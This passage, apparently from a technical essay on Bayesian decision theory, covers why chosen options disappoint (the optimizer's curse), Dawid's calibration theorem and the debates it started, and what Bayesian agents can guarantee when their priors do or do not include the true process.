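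Average disappointment grows with the number of options, because a larger set produces a more extreme winning estimate. With v at 0.25, it rises from 0.28 with three options to 0.52 with ten, 0.84 with 100 and 1.09 with 1,000. On average, the agent forecasts two and a half times the value it delivers, however many options it has.

An auditor could miss this error by averaging the gap between forecasts and true values across every option, chosen or not. That average would be zero, because the three estimates and the true values both average zero before selection. A plot of true values against forecasts would reveal the error, since true values would rise by only 0.4 for each unit of forecast.

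Average disappointment of zero across the chosen options also doesn't prove that the prior is correct. Suppose v is 4 and the agent still assumes it is 1, but also believes the options average 1.14 when they average zero. Trusting the estimates too little lowers its forecast by 0.57 on average, and the inflated mean raises it by 0.57. The two errors cancel, but they would not if the number of options changed.

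Mudd and colleagues' simulations of online experiments showed the same pattern. With the correct prior, the errors for selected experiments centred on zero, whatever the selection threshold. When the analysis assumed an average effect of zero but the true average was higher, it shrank the forecasts too much. When the true effects had heavier tails than the normal prior allowed, the forecasts were sometimes less accurate than the raw estimates.

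None of the errors in the table changes which option the agent picks. All the estimates are equally noisy, so the options rank the same whether the agent halves the estimates or multiplies them by 0.2 or 0.8. Berman and colleagues point out more generally that regret depends only on which option is selected, not on its estimate. In the first row the options are all worth the same, so there is disappointment but no regret. In the second row average regret is 0.23 because noise sometimes makes a worse option look best. Correcting the prior would make the agent's estimates more accurate but leave this regret unchanged.

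An exaggerated forecast can be harmless when the agent has to choose one of several similar options, but when the agent can decline them all, it can lead to starting a project that should not have gone ahead. Suppose v is 0.25, the highest estimate is 1.0, and the agent could instead have something that is certainly worth 0.3. The agent forecasts 0.5 for the uncertain option and takes it. The correct forecast is 0.2, so the agent gives up 0.1.

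### A wrong prior that changes the choice

A sure thing is an option whose estimate has no noise. The same problem arises whenever some estimates are noisier than others, because a wrong prior then shrinks them by the wrong amounts relative to one another.

Suppose the true values have a variance of 1 but the agent's prior has a variance of 9. The agent has two options, and the second option's estimate is higher but much noisier.

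| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Agent's forecast (prior variance 9) | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Correct forecast (prior variance 1) | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The agent picks the second option and forecasts 1.11, but it should expect 0.32, so its expected disappointment is 0.79. The first option would have been worth 0.80 on average, so the agent also loses an average of 0.48 by not choosing it. A wide prior makes large true values seem plausible, so the agent takes a high estimate as evidence of a high true value even when the measurement was poor.

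The prior has to be badly wrong before this pair of estimates leads the agent to choose the wrong option. With any prior variance below 6, it would choose the first option. With a variance of 2, twice the correct figure, its forecast would be 0.89, only 0.09 too high.

These estimates are also unlucky. Averaged over all the pairs of estimates that could arise with the same noise and the same true values, the agent forecasts 0.75 and receives 0.35. With the correct prior it would forecast 0.40 and receive 0.40. The two priors lead to different choices about 16% of the time, and the wrong prior reduces what the agent receives by an average of 0.05 per decision. It still harms the forecasts more than the choices. An observer would see little of this from outcomes alone, since 0.35 is close to 0.40, and would need a record of the forecasts as well.

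### Rational agents who find each other overoptimistic

People can disagree about particular options as well as about a whole population of them. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) uses such disagreements to explain why people overestimate their chances of success. Its agents are rational but have differing priors, so they disagree even when they have the same evidence. Each agent picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed. He is therefore more likely to pick an action whose chances he has overestimated than one whose chances he has underestimated, just as an analyst tends to pick an option whose estimate is inflated by noise.

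A simple example shows how much disappointment an observer might expect. Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, must each choose one of three plans. Each assigns every plan a probability of success, and all these probabilities are independent draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ana picks the plan she thinks most likely to succeed, and on average she gives it a 75% chance. Ben gives the same plan a 50% chance on average, because his probabilities are unrelated to hers. He therefore expects her to be disappointed by 25 percentage points on average, and she expects the same of him. With ten plans, each would give their own choice a 91% chance on average, and the other would still give it 50%.

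Neither Ana nor Ben has any data, so the gap in the formula is the difference between their priors for the chosen plan. Ana tends to choose plans for which her prior is higher than Ben's. Unsystematic disagreement about individual options always creates this tendency. A shared mistake about the spread of the options can go in either direction, as the −0.57 in the table shows.

Van den Steen derived several other familiar biases from the same mechanism, including the tendency to credit success to one's own choice and blame failure on circumstances. Suppose Ana's project succeeds only if her plan is sound and the market is favourable, and everyone gives the market a 50% chance of being favourable. Ana thinks the plan has a 75% chance of being sound, and Ben thinks 50%. If the project fails, Bayes' rule implies that Ana should put the chance that the plan was unsound at 40% and Ben should put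 it at 67%, so Ana is more inclined than Ben to blame the market. *Skill or Luck?*, an earlier working paper (Van den Steen, 2002), added that two people's estimates of their own contributions to a joint result will often sum to more than 100%, and that these biases hinder learning.

*Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) found a similar effect on confidence. It considered agents who disagree about how precise their information is. Such an agent gives too much weight to sources whose precision he overestimates and too little to the others. For example, suppose an observer believes that two measurements both have a noise variance of 1, while the agent thinks that the first has a precision (one over the variance) of 1.5 and the second 0.5. The agent is right about their average precision, but he weights them three to one and believes that the combined estimate has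 a variance of 0.5. The observer calculates that its variance is 0.625 and that equal weights would have achieved 0.5. Van den Steen found that this overconfidence tends to grow as agents get more data.

An agent that is too confident in its estimates shrinks them too little, so it would also tend to overpromise on the options it picks. Lemoine (2025) found that Bayesian agents on average misjudge their own ability, but that they can become underconfident as well as overconfident, depending on how predictable the consequences of their efforts are.

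Ana and Ben can each validly calculate that the other will be disappointed, so Van den Steen's argument does not establish who is right. If Ana thought Ben's doubts reflected knowledge she lacked, she would treat his opinion as evidence and move her own toward it. The model is about people who still disagree after sharing their information.

### Whether the observer just has another prior

This suggests the objection that the agent has no reason to care what an outside observer with different opinions expects, because the observer's distribution q is a prior and a noise model, just like p.

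If q is only another person's opinion, I'd concede nothing less than the whole point: the objection is right.

An agent that assumes a variance of 1 and an observer who assumes 0.25 are in the same position as Ana and Ben. The observer expects the agent to be disappointed by 0.28. The observer would forecast only a fifth of the winning estimate, so the agent expects the observer to be pleasantly surprised by 0.36. Both calculations are correct, and neither gives the other party a reason to change its assumption. If the observer persuaded the agent that the variance might be 0.25, the agent would have a new prior and would again expect no disappointment.

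But the agent and the observer also disagree about something measurable. Suppose that after each choice, someone measures the chosen option again, with fresh noise of variance 1. The new measurement played no part in the selection, so selection does not inflate it. The agent expects its forecasts to match the new measurements on average, while the observer expects the forecasts to be 0.28 higher on average. After about 60 independent choices, a gap of 0.28 would be twice the standard error of the average gap, so the data would begin to favour one prediction over the other. This test uses neither prior. It assumes only that the new noise averages zero and that the option has not changed between measurements.

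Mudd and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with 167 experiments at Meta that teams had repeated on new samples. They measured the average absolute difference between each forecast and the result of the repeat, in thousandths:

| Forecast | Average absolute difference from the repeat |
|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 |
| Bayesian, with one prior variance for all experiments | 1.121 |
| Bayesian, with the prior variance adjusted to each experiment | 1.012 |

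The prior with a single variance improved on the raw estimates but shrank the winners too much. The researchers attributed this to differences between experiments, including a few very large effects, that the prior did not account for. Their own method, in the last row, shrinks large effects much less.

An absolute difference counts overestimates and underestimates alike and includes the noise in the repeat, so it doesn't measure average disappointment. The researchers were also testing their own method on their own company's data. But the repeats used new samples of users or advertisers, so the finding that one prior shrank estimates too much is more than a disagreement about priors.

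Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive, and for many choices it is impossible. A government that picks one of three sites for a dam cannot build there sixty times. In such a case q remains an opinion, but the people involved can still use the formula to work out how much their disagreement matters. If they differ only over whether the variance is 0.25 or 1, their estimates of the chosen site's value differ by an average of 0.28 with three sites and would differ by 1.09 with a thousand.

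## Whether a long record must match the forecasts

A particular dam is built only once, but a firm, a hospital or a weather office makes similar choices for decades, and its forecasts and outcomes form a record. Zero expected disappointment does not imply that half of those outcomes will fall short of their forecasts, or that the average shortfall will converge to zero as the record grows.

### A ticket that nearly always disappoints

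A lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing is a more extreme version of the research project that usually yields nothing. Its forecast value is 1 and its expected shortfall is zero, but its disappointment rate is 99%. Someone who buys a hundred tickets has a 37% chance of winning nothing. They would then have a hundred disappointments and an average shortfall of 1, although the forecast was exactly right. After 10,000 tickets, the average shortfall would probably be within 0.2 of zero, but the disappointment rate would still be about 99%.

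Conversely, a decision-maker can have a low disappointment rate even when his forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose someone sells these tickets for 1 each, wrongly believing that only one in 200 wins. He forecasts a profit of 0.50 per ticket. He makes 1 on 99% of tickets, so his disappointment rate is 1%. But his true average profit is zero, so his average disappointment is 0.50.

Half of the outcomes will fall short only if the forecast is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The ticket's median is zero. The mean and median of a normal distribution are the same, so the top charity's forecast in titotal's simulation was as likely to be too low as too high.

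Whether average disappointment converges to zero also depends on how the forecast errors on different occasions are related. Suppose a coin toss that the agent never sees determines whether all of the agent's forecasts are 1 too high or all are 1 too low. The agent expects zero disappointment from each choice, but it knows in advance that its long-run average disappointment will be either 1 or −1.

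### Dawid's calibration theorem

Dawid proved the main result about long records in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). His example is a weather forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain the next day. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance, 80% of the days to which he gives 80%, and so on.

Let Y_i be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it stays dry. The forecaster has a probability distribution over everything he might ever observe, and his beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. His forecast for day i is P_i = E[Y_i | everything he knows on day i − 1], which includes whether it rained on each day before day i.

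An auditor picks a set of days on which to compare forecasts with the weather. She can pick any set she likes, such as every day, every Sunday, the days after rain, or the days with a forecast close to 30%, as long as she decides on each day before she knows its weather. Otherwise she could pick only dry days, and the frequency of rain in her set would be zero whatever the forecasts were.

According to the theorem, if the set grows without end, the gap between the share of its days with rain and the average forecast for all its days shrinks to zero. This happens with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. The result holds whether he believes that the weather is independent from day to day, runs in cycles or is about to change permanently.

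The proof treats the forecast errors as winnings in a fair game, which mathematicians call a martingale.

1. The error on day i is e_i = Y_i − P_i. Given what the forecaster knows the day before, its expected value is zero.
2. Errors on different days are uncorrelated. When the forecaster makes a later forecast, for day j, he already knows the earlier error e_i, so E[e_i e_j] = E[e_i × E[e_j | known on day j − 1]] = 0.
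3. The variance of each error is at most 1/4, so the average of n selected errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n). Its standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000.
4. Step 3 makes a large gap unlikely on any particular late date. To show that the gap vanishes for good, Dawid divides the nth selected error by n and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance settles at a finite limit with probability one, and a standard result called Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors tends to zero.

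### From rain to chosen actions

Dawid notes that the same proof works for quantities other than yes-or-no events, provided that the variance of each error, given what the forecaster knows beforehand, stays below a fixed bound. The proof also holds if the forecaster chooses each day which event or quantity to forecast. Together, these extensions cover an agent that picks an action.

In round t, let F_t be the forecast for the option the agent picks and R_t the outcome, so that disappointment is D_t = F_t − R_t. Given everything the agent knows when it picks, the expected value of D_t is zero, whatever rule it uses for picking. If it learns each outcome before the next choice, the theorem gives

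(D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n) / n → 0

with probability one under the agent's own distribution. The agent does not need to learn how the rejected options would have turned out.

The diner's evenings score between 0 and 10, so the variance of each error is at most 25, and the standard deviation of her average disappointment after 100 dinners is at most 0.5. The lottery ticket also meets the condition, with a variance of 99. An agent whose stakes double with every decision does not meet it, because its latest error can outweigh all the earlier ones combined, and the average may never converge.

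An auditor can also apply the theorem to part of the record, such as the choices made from more than ten options or those with a forecast above 8. The agent is certain that its disappointment averages zero in each such group, if the group is large enough. It does not have this certainty about a group selected by outcome. For example, a newspaper that writes only about failed projects will find that their forecasts were too high, even if the forecasts for all projects were right on average.

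### What changes without feedback

Step 2 of the proof requires that the forecaster know his earlier errors. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed theorems showing that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if he learns the outcome of every earlier event before each new forecast. They also considered a forecaster who gets no outcome feedback and whose events are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to his probabilities. He expects to be calibrated on these events only if he regards them as independent.

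The doctor who treats every recovery rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives each new patient a 50% chance of recovery if she never learns what happened to the earlier ones. To her, the recoveries are exchangeable but not independent, since learning of one would make her think another more likely. She sees only a 10% chance that the true recovery rate is within five percentage points of 50%, so she expects her forecasts to be badly off in the long run, although she cannot tell in which direction. If she does learn the outcomes, her forecasts approach the actual recovery rate.

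The same thing happens with chosen actions. Suppose the diner takes a job booking restaurants for tourists, who leave town without telling her how dinner was. She thinks tourists may enjoy restaurants more or less than reviewers do, by the same amount at every restaurant. She assigns the resulting error in her forecasts a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. She cannot learn anything about this error from more reviews.

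Each booking has an expected disappointment of zero. Over thousands of bookings, the random variation between evenings averages out, leaving her with an average disappointment equal to the shared error. By her own calculation, this average has a 16% chance of exceeding 0.5, a 16% chance of being a pleasant surprise of more than 0.5, and only a 16% chance of lying within 0.1 of zero.

Now suppose the tourists do report back and, apart from the shared error, each evening differs from her forecast by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 2. She can then estimate the shared error from the reports and correct later forecasts for it. The table gives the standard deviation of her average disappointment, as she calculates it in advance.

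| Number of bookings | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Feedback makes little difference over ten bookings, when luck dominates. Over a thousand, she can count on the average only with feedback. A fixed delay would slow the improvement but not prevent it. If every report arrived ten bookings late, she could still apply the theorem to every eleventh booking. But an agency that approves hundreds of dams before the first one has operated for long is effectively making those decisions without feedback.

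Harrison's *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) argues more generally that anyone unsure of their own calibration should never regard two events as independent. The height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury are unrelated, but if the same person estimates both, a habit of guessing too low would affect both estimates. Someone who treats a hundred such estimates as independent assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to 80 or more of the true values exceeding her medians. If that happened, she would have good reason to think that her errors were related.

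### A bad record that changes nothing

Harrison's advice doesn't help a forecaster who gets feedback. Suppose that each day he announces a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, and 80 of the last 100 days have been hotter than his median. He may well have raised his forecasts after each hot day. But he calculates his next median using the whole record, and by definition he must give a 50% chance to a day hotter than that median. So under any coherent distribution, whether each day is hotter than its median is like an independent toss of a fair coin. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster with feedback has to dismiss the possibility that he is miscalibrated, "however strong the evidence against him might be".

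This also rules out recalibration, which means adjusting a forecast to match the forecaster's record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, so he changes his next 30% to 20%. If both figures are based on the same information, he is giving two probabilities to one event, which is incoherent. His record can't justify the change, because he already knew it when he arrived at 30%.

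The diner's correction for tourists is different because her model included the possibility of a shared error from the start. Bayes' rule itself therefore lowers her forecasts after a run of disappointing reports. She would become incoherent only if she subtracted something more from the resulting posterior mean because her record still looked poor.

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, found a second obstacle, which does not depend on feedback. They considered rules that replace each stated probability p with a number f(p) that depends only on p. Suppose ten equally matched horses run a race, so each has a 10% chance of winning. The rule must give all ten the same new figure, and the figures must add up to 100%, so each horse stays at 10%. The chance that one of three particular horses wins must then stay at 30%, so the rule cannot lower it to 20%.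 The argument works for any number of horses, so the only rule that keeps coherent probabilities coherent is the one that leaves them all unchanged.

Forecasts of value have a similar problem. A manager who cuts every forecast by a tenth would value a guaranteed payment of 100 at 90. A manager who subtracts 0.5 from every forecast would subtract 0.5 for two dinners forecast as a pair, but a total of 1 if the same dinners were forecast separately. A correction limited to one kind of forecast can avoid this. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain too often. He might change 80% for rain to 70% and 20% for no rain to 30%. Dawid's objection still applies if the forecaster had already used his record to reach 80%.

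These results assume that the original numbers are coherent probabilities, and people's stated probabilities often aren't. Recalibrating those might improve them, but Kadane and Fischhoff warn that it can also make them worse. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction learned from a hard test would make their probabilities on an easy test less accurate. Kadane and Fischhoff recommend prompt, unambiguous feedback instead. Kadane and Lichtenstein had earlier suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

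### Dawid's doubts about coherence

Dawid regarded his own theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Coherence requires a forecaster to give his own miscalibration a probability of zero, yet forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no realistic forecaster is certain of his own calibration. The requirement also conflicts with what the leading Bayesian Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that could happen. Dawid accepted exceptions for events one can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board, but he did not think miscalibration was such an event.

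Dawid suggested that a forecaster should treat his own distribution as a hospital treats a diagnostic program. The hospital uses the program while it seems to work, and repairs or replaces it if its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients. A forecaster who does this is incoherent, as Dawid admitted, and has no guarantee that the new forecasts will be better. He could not find clear principles for deciding when to give up a distribution, but he thought the general lesson unavoidable.

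Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. But he thought no human being could have the distribution the theorem assumes. That person would have to list everything he might ever learn, including future discoveries in meteorology, decide in advance how he would respond to each, and never forget anything. Kadane thought it reasonable for such a person to expect to learn, in the infinitely distant future, everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. He also pointed out that no finite record contradicts a claim about an infinite one.

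Kadane's comment explains why recalibration can make sense in practice. A real forecaster writes down a simplified model, not the full distribution used in the theorem. When he changes the model after a bad year, he may be adding doubts that he always had but left out for convenience. *The calibration question* proposes that someone with a bad record should weigh the possibility that they were unlucky against the possibility that they knew too little.

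The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to do this weighing if he gives the second possibility a probability above zero. Suppose he had started with one chance in a million that some fault in his thinking made his medians so low that 80% of days would be hotter. After 80 such days in 100, the odds would be more than 200 to 1 that he had the fault, and he would raise his medians. If he had started with a probability of zero, no record could have raised it.

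But once he has allowed for this fault, it is part of his distribution, and the theorem applies to the enlarged distribution too. He is again certain that he will be calibrated, though there may be another fault he has not considered. Correcting the calibration curve isn't enough either. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, and he forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. His curve looks perfect because it rains on half of all days, but it rains on 80% of the days after rain and 20% of the days after a dry day.

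### No prior is calibrated everywhere

A forecaster could remove the conflict altogether only with a prior that was calibrated whatever the weather did. Dawid doubted that such a prior existed but did not rule it out. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that there is none.

Take any forecaster, and let the true process set the chance of rain from his forecast x:

- If x is 50% or less, the true chance is x + 50%.
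- If x is above 50%, the true chance is 100% − x.

A forecast of 30% makes the true chance of rain 80%, and a forecast of 80% makes it 20%. No forecast equals the chance it produces, so whichever number the forecaster uses repeatedly, the frequency of rain on those days will approach a different number. Knowing the whole record and updating perfectly will not help him, because the process responds to the forecast itself.

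Unlike the weather, some outcomes depend on forecasts. A published forecast that a road will be clear can fill it with cars, and a firm that announces high expected profits in a new market may attract competitors who eliminate those profits. A Bayesian with feedback is still certain that its disappointments will average zero in such cases, but it may be wrong. Oakes's proof constructs one process for each prior under which that prior is miscalibrated, so it doesn't show how many other such processes there are. A prior may be calibrated under a wide range of processes if its model contains the truth, and a forecaster who randomises can win some versions of the game without any prior.

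### Whether failure is typical

In a 1985 comment on Oakes's proof, Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences of outcomes, and concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid replied that these sequences are still sparse in one sense, because any Bayesian forecaster whose forecasts a computer could calculate gives zero probability to the set of all sequences on which no computable method is calibrated.

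In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot answered Dawid using a different measure of size. He used a weak test of calibration, which groups the days by whether the forecast chance of snow was below 50%. A forecaster passes if the average gap between forecast and weather tends to zero in each group, or if a group contains only finitely many days.

Belot then imagined two players who take turns writing the weather record, each adding any finite number of days. The first player wants the forecaster to pass and the second wants him to fail. On her turn, the second player makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Each of these days adds an error of at least 0.5, always in the same direction within its group. If she continues long enough, the average gap in one of the groups reaches at least 0.25, whatever the first player has written. She does this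 on every turn, so the gaps can never both settle at zero.

Topologists call the set of sequences that the first player is aiming for *meagre* if the second player can always win such a game, and they call the sequences outside it typical. In this sense, every forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences, yet every Bayesian is certain of being calibrated. Belot asked whether it can be rational to be certain of success at a task when success is rare among the possibilities. He made a broader case in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride), where the task is to converge on the truth about a hypothesis as evidence accumulates. Most of the published replies address that article, but they also bear on calibration.

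The main weakness of the argument is that "typical" in this sense does not mean "probable". *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. Under the ordinary model of coin tossing, the share of heads tends to one half with probability one. But the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set. In a typical sequence, the share of heads swings forever between values close to 0 and close to 1. If modesty meant giving zero probability to every meagre set, a modest person would have to be certain that the coin would behave in this bizarre way, and no evidence would change her mind.

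Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), think this reply targets a stronger claim than Belot needs. He can agree that certainty about the coin is reasonable and still object that Bayesians forbid doubt everywhere, when a rational person should at least be allowed some doubt about her own success in some of the cases where failure is typical. The coin example does not answer this weaker objection, because it does not explain why a theory of rationality should forbid an attitude that seems sensible.

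One answer is to drop countable additivity, which the convergence theorems assume. Under this rule, the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. De Finetti rejected it because it prohibits a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Each ticket would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. The philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2016 that an agent who keeps only the rule for finitely many events can give a positive probability to failing in a typical case, and Nielsen and Stewart defend and extend his answer. Weatherson gives a different answer in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2015), arguing that Belot's objection succeeds against Bayesians with one precise probability for everything but does not carry over neatly to those with imprecise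 probabilities.

Elga's answer helps little over a record of realistic length, because steps 1 to 3 of Dawid's proof involve no infinite sums. A forecaster who works only from past rain and dry days must still give at most a 1% chance to a gap of five percentage points or more between forecasts and outcomes after 10,000 days. Dawid believed his conclusion would hold without countable additivity.

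Schervish doubted that calibration mattered so much. In a passage from his 1985 comment, quoted in *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, a thread on the Stan forum, he wrote that the purpose of probabilistic induction is to learn what one can from the past and adjust one's uncertainty about what comes next. He could not see what role calibration had in that. A forecast can certainly be calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Likewise, an agent that chose restaurants at random and forecast the town's average would have no average disappointment but a good deal of regret. But a forecast of value is a claim about what people will receive, so someone who relies on it has a reason to care if it is regularly too high. In *Coherence and calibration*,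 Draper (2006) argues that Bayesian work needs to be both coherent and calibrated.

Cisewski and colleagues propose to judge modesty by whether people who disagree can settle their dispute with shared evidence. They rely on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires the parties to agree about which events have probability zero. Each party is then certain that their forecasts will converge as the evidence grows. A failure to converge can identify an immodest opinion.

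Suppose the forecaster who says 50% every day is certain that each day's weather is independent of the day before, while a colleague allows for a connection. In a town where the weather repeats itself 80% of the time, the colleague's forecast of rain for days after rain will approach 80%, while his will stay at about 50% however many years of records they share. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that two sequences of forecasts that both satisfy his criterion of calibration must eventually agree. These two forecasters never agree, so at least one of them must fail the criterion, and an auditor can find out which by looking only at the days after rain.

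## When the agent's assurance holds in the actual world

The colleague who allows for a connection between one day's weather and the next can learn from the records, because the colleague's prior gives that possibility some weight. Realizability is the assumption that an agent's prior likewise gives some weight to the true process. If this assumption holds, part of what a Bayesian believes about its own disappointment is also true in the actual world.

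### What a positive weight guarantees

Suppose the agent's prior p is a mixture of hypotheses about how values and data arise, and the true process q is one of them, with weight w. For any event A, the agent's probability p(A) is at least w × q(A), because the other hypotheses can only add to it. Therefore

q(A) ≤ p(A) / w

Let A be a very large shortfall, to which the agent gives a probability of 0.1%. If w is 0.01, the true probability of A is at most 10%. If w is 0.0001, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,000%, which does not constrain the true probability.

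The same inequality holds for the average of any nonnegative quantity. One example is the positive part of disappointment, which counts each shortfall in full and each pleasant surprise as zero. Its true average is at most 1/w times the average the agent expects.

Because disappointment can be negative, an agent whose expected disappointment is zero may still be disappointed on average in the actual world. The expectation is weighted across hypotheses, so shortfalls under one can cancel pleasant surprises under another. Suppose the agent gives a project a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth nothing, so it forecasts 9.9. If the project is in fact worthless, the agent's disappointment is 9.9. This possibility adds only 0.099 to the agent's expected disappointment, and the 99% chance of a pleasant surprise of 0.1 cancels it. The positive part of disappointment also has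 an expected value of 0.099, so with w at 0.01 the bound allows a true average of 9.9. The agent's actual disappointment equals that bound, so no tighter bound can hold in general.

Anything the agent is certain of under p also has probability one under q, however small w is, because an event with probability zero under p has probability zero under q. By Dawid's theorem, an agent with outcome feedback is certain that its average disappointment will converge to zero, provided that the variance of its errors stays bounded. The average therefore does converge to zero, with probability one, under every process to which the agent's prior gives positive weight.

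A process can therefore be certain to defeat the agent only if the agent's prior assigns it no weight. If the weather always goes against the forecast, as it does on the turns of Belot's second player, the forecaster never gives more than a 50% chance to what actually happens. The probability he gives to the actual weather over the first n days is then at most 1 in 2ⁿ. If he had given this process a weight of one in a million, that probability could never have fallen below one in a million.

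### How much a small weight costs in the long run

Dawid's theorem does not specify how long convergence takes. For outcomes that lie between 0 and 1, the weight w gives an answer.

1. After any number of outcomes, the agent's probability for the data is at least w times the true probability. The logarithm of the true probability divided by the agent's is therefore at most ln(1/w).
2. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each outcome. The true average of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's predictive distribution is from the true one. It is never negative. The divergences for the whole record therefore add up to at most ln(1/w) on average, however long the record is.
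3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the squared gap between the agent's forecast and the true mean is at most half the divergence. The squared gaps therefore add up to at most ½ ln(1/w) on average.
4. Over n choices, average disappointment is then at most √(ln(1/w) / 2n) in expectation under the true process.

On the diner's scale from 0 to 10, this gives the following upper limits:

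| Prior weight on the true process | 100 choices | 1,000 choices | 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.15 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.63 | 0.83 | 0.26 |

Reducing the weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 made the bound on a single large shortfall useless, but it raises these limits by only about 40%. An agent that thought the truth very unlikely can therefore still have a useful bound on its disappointment if it makes thousands of choices with feedback, but not if it makes one irreversible choice.

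Two qualifications apply. First, the agent learns only about the options it takes. If an early run of bad reviews keeps the diner away from the best restaurant in town, her forecasts for the places where she eats can become accurate while her regret continues. Second, many priors give zero weight to every exact hypothesis. The doctor who treats all recovery rates as equally likely gives no weight to a rate of exactly 30%, but she still learns the rate from her patients, because her prior gives weight to every range around 30%, however narrow.

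### What an agent learns when the truth is missing

If no hypothesis in the prior is true, the posterior usually concentrates on the one that diverges least from the truth. For the forecaster who assumes that days are independent, that hypothesis is a 50% chance of rain every day, the best description of the weather that his assumption allows.

The posterior may also fail to settle. Suppose an agent bets on each toss of a fair coin and receives 1 if it calls the toss correctly. It is sure that the coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time and starts with equal weight on each hypothesis. Every head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and every tail divides them by three. When there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds are 59,049 to 1. In a long series of fair tosses, the lead repeatedly switches between heads and tails, so the agent swings from near-certainty in one hypothesis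 to near-certainty in the other.

In most rounds the agent forecasts about 0.75 for its bet, but on average it receives 0.5. Its average disappointment approaches 0.25 and never improves, although it has complete feedback and updates perfectly. If it always had to bet on heads, its forecasts would be too high in some periods and too low in others, but because it can choose its side, they are too high in both kinds of period.

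A small prior probability on the truth would fix this. If the agent had assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the coin being fair, that hypothesis would become about as probable as the other two combined after 48 tosses split evenly between heads and tails. After 100 such tosses, the odds in its favor would exceed 1,700 to 1.

Economists call the value on which a misspecified estimate settles the pseudo-true value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, asked when a Bayesian should base a decision on it. To remove sampling noise, they supposed that the researcher knows the distribution of the data perfectly. Her model implies several equations that the quantity of interest must satisfy, and because the model is wrong, no value satisfies them all. The pseudo-true value is the compromise that fits them best. For example, a researcher estimating the average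 effect of a treatment might have two natural experiments that would give the same answer if everyone responded alike, but they affect different people and give different answers.

For the class of priors they studied, Andrews and colleagues found that the posterior concentrates on this best-fitting compromise only if the researcher believes that her model's errors are negligible, and continues to believe that they are as small as the data permit even after the data show that the model is badly wrong. Small changes to the prior can prevent this concentration, so researchers with different priors can still disagree even with unlimited data. There is therefore no general reason to base a decision on the best-fitting value.

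The proposed remedy is an interval around the pseudo-true value that widens as the conflict between the equations grows. It contains the true value with the stated probability under every prior in the class considered, without assuming any limit on the size of the model's error. The more obvious approach is to assume a fixed limit on that error, but then the range of possible values oddly narrows as the model fits worse. The interval's coverage is still an average over a prior, however, so it depends on some prior in the class describing the truth correctly.

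An agent can list the truth as a possibility without giving it weight. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical choice by Netflix between a standard film and a personalised one. Half of a group of users would like the standard film. If the personalised film suits the group, each user likes it with a probability between 0.6 and 1, which can differ from user to user. If it doesn't, every user likes it with probability 1/3. Suppose the personalised film doesn't suit the group, and one user in three has liked it.

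Maximum likelihood keeps whichever process makes the data most probable. In one of the processes in which the film suits the group, the probability of liking it is 1 for each user who did and 0.6 for each user who did not. For every three users, this process gives the observed responses a probability of 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with 0.148 under the true process. Maximum likelihood therefore discards the true process, and Netflix recommends a film that a third of users like. If Netflix had ignored the data and guarded against the worst case, it would have recommended the standard film, which half of users like.

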